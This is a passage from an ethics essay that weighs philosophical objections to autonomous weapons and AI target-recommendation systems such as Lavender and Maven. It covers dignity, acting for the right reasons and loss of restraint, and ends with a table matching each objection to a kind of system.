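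In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in favour of other human beings, who can grasp the value of the life they take. On their view, a commander cannot pass that permission to a robot. The proposal explains why artillery is acceptable and a robot is not, but no soldier has explicitly agreed to these terms. It also does not explain what is wrong with a robot killing a civilian, who never gave up that right.

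The dignity argument can apply to software that only makes recommendations. An Israeli officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. If that is accurate, a human approved each strike but hardly considered the person targeted. The argument does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, unless the gun hits an aircraft with people on board.

### Acting for the right reasons

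In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules cannot exercise it. This argument is weaker against networks that learn from examples, although learning to recognise launchers is not moral judgement either.

Their other argument would hold even if the machine always chose the right targets. They think people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He attacks only lawful targets, yet something still seems wrong with letting him fight. A machine has no moral reasons, so they think it resembles a soldier who kills the right people, but never because killing them is justified.

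Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) describes the objection as "pro tanto", meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. A machine that saved many civilians might therefore be acceptable. Robillard replies, as he does to Sparrow, that the machine makes no real decision. The reasons that count belong to the people behind it, just as a bullet has no reasons and we judge the person who fires it.

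*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people use to offload it. A weapon with nobody in the loop can still extend the will of the person who sends it.

Good reasons for launching a weapon are enough only if they still apply to the person it kills. Suppose a commander sends a munition into a closed depot to destroy a launcher before it can fire. If it does so, the crew dies for the commander's reason. But if the launcher has broken down and its crew is waiting beside it to surrender, the munition still attacks, although the reason for the order no longer applies. A soldier who shared the commander's purpose might notice this and hold fire. The human deployer's reasons therefore answer the objection when the facts are unlikely to change, which is also when a system best satisfies the tracking condition for meaningful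 human control.

When software recommends targets, a human still does the killing, but may do it for a poor reason. An officer might approve a strike because the software listed the target, which does not justify the strike even if the listing is correct. A reason that could justify it is that the target is about to fire at the airbase. An officer who approves the strike because of the listing fails the test that Purves and his co-authors set for machines.

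### Systematic killing and restraint

Arkin hopes that machines without anger or fear would kill fewer people unlawfully. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that some of the worst killing in history was systematic and calm. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research site at Utrecht University, their comparisons include the Nazi classification of human beings. Renic and Schwarz argue that routine killing erodes the authority and sense of responsibility of those who carry it out and reduces those they target to objects without rights. They think autonomous weapons reproduce this pattern and sometimes intensify it.

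Nazi history shows that an absence of anger does not guarantee restraint. It is weaker evidence that routine destroys restraint, because the Nazis already intended to murder civilians and built the routine to do it. Classification can also protect people, because a force must tell launchers from cranes, and fighters from civilians, to obey the rule of distinction.

The claim may apply more directly to recommending software than to an unsupervised weapon, because only people can lose restraint. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that users of Maven could sign off as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato" of clicks on "Accept". Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this kind of surrender of judgement the most pressing ethical risk, and worries that commanders will use machines as a pretext for it. He is less worried about machines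 gaining moral standing.

Clicking through targets quickly does not prove that a reviewer has stopped caring. Staff may have studied those targets for weeks, or the reviewer may be influenced by automation bias. A reviewer who had lost restraint, by contrast, would believe that the identification was right and worry less than before about the people nearby.

A force could test Renic and Schwarz's claim by planting files in which the target is real but the expected civilian harm is clearly excessive. If reviewers refused fewer of these files after months of fast work than at the start, but still caught as many wrong identifications, that would support the claim. A control group working at a slower pace would show whether speed was the cause. Neither of Renic and Schwarz's articles reports such an experiment.

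Zampaglione and colleagues describe drone pilots who are distressed after causing deaths and watching them in high definition. Software that spared people this sight might protect their health, but it might also remove something that makes them hesitate. Distress can also lead to errors, according to the same article, so a force should not preserve it as a safeguard.

### Which objections apply to which systems

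The debate overstates how much depends on the human's position in the loop. Moral judgement of an attack also depends on whether the target is a person and whether anyone has time to think.

| Objection | Recommending software | Supervised weapons | Unsupervised weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow's responsibility gap | Only in a weaker form, when reviewers cannot check what they approve | Not to present systems | Only to weapons that form their own aims, which present ones do not |
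| Difficulty of tracing who is at fault | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dignity | If it lists people whom reviewers barely consider | If they attack people faster than a supervisor can think | If they attack people |
| No right reasons | If the reviewer's only reason is the listing | If there is no time to judge | Yes, though less where the commander's reasons are sure to hold |
| Loss of restraint | Yes, most directly | Among supervisors who learn never to intervene | Among the commanders who launch them |

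According to *War criminality* (2022), the campaign group Article 36 wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and those that target people directly rather than military vehicles. Prohibiting the second kind would meet much of the dignity objection. It would still allow a munition that searches for launchers, though, and a launcher's crew might die as surely as if the munition had searched for them. It would also not cover a program that ranks people for an officer to approve every 45 seconds, although the objections about dignity and restraint both apply to it.
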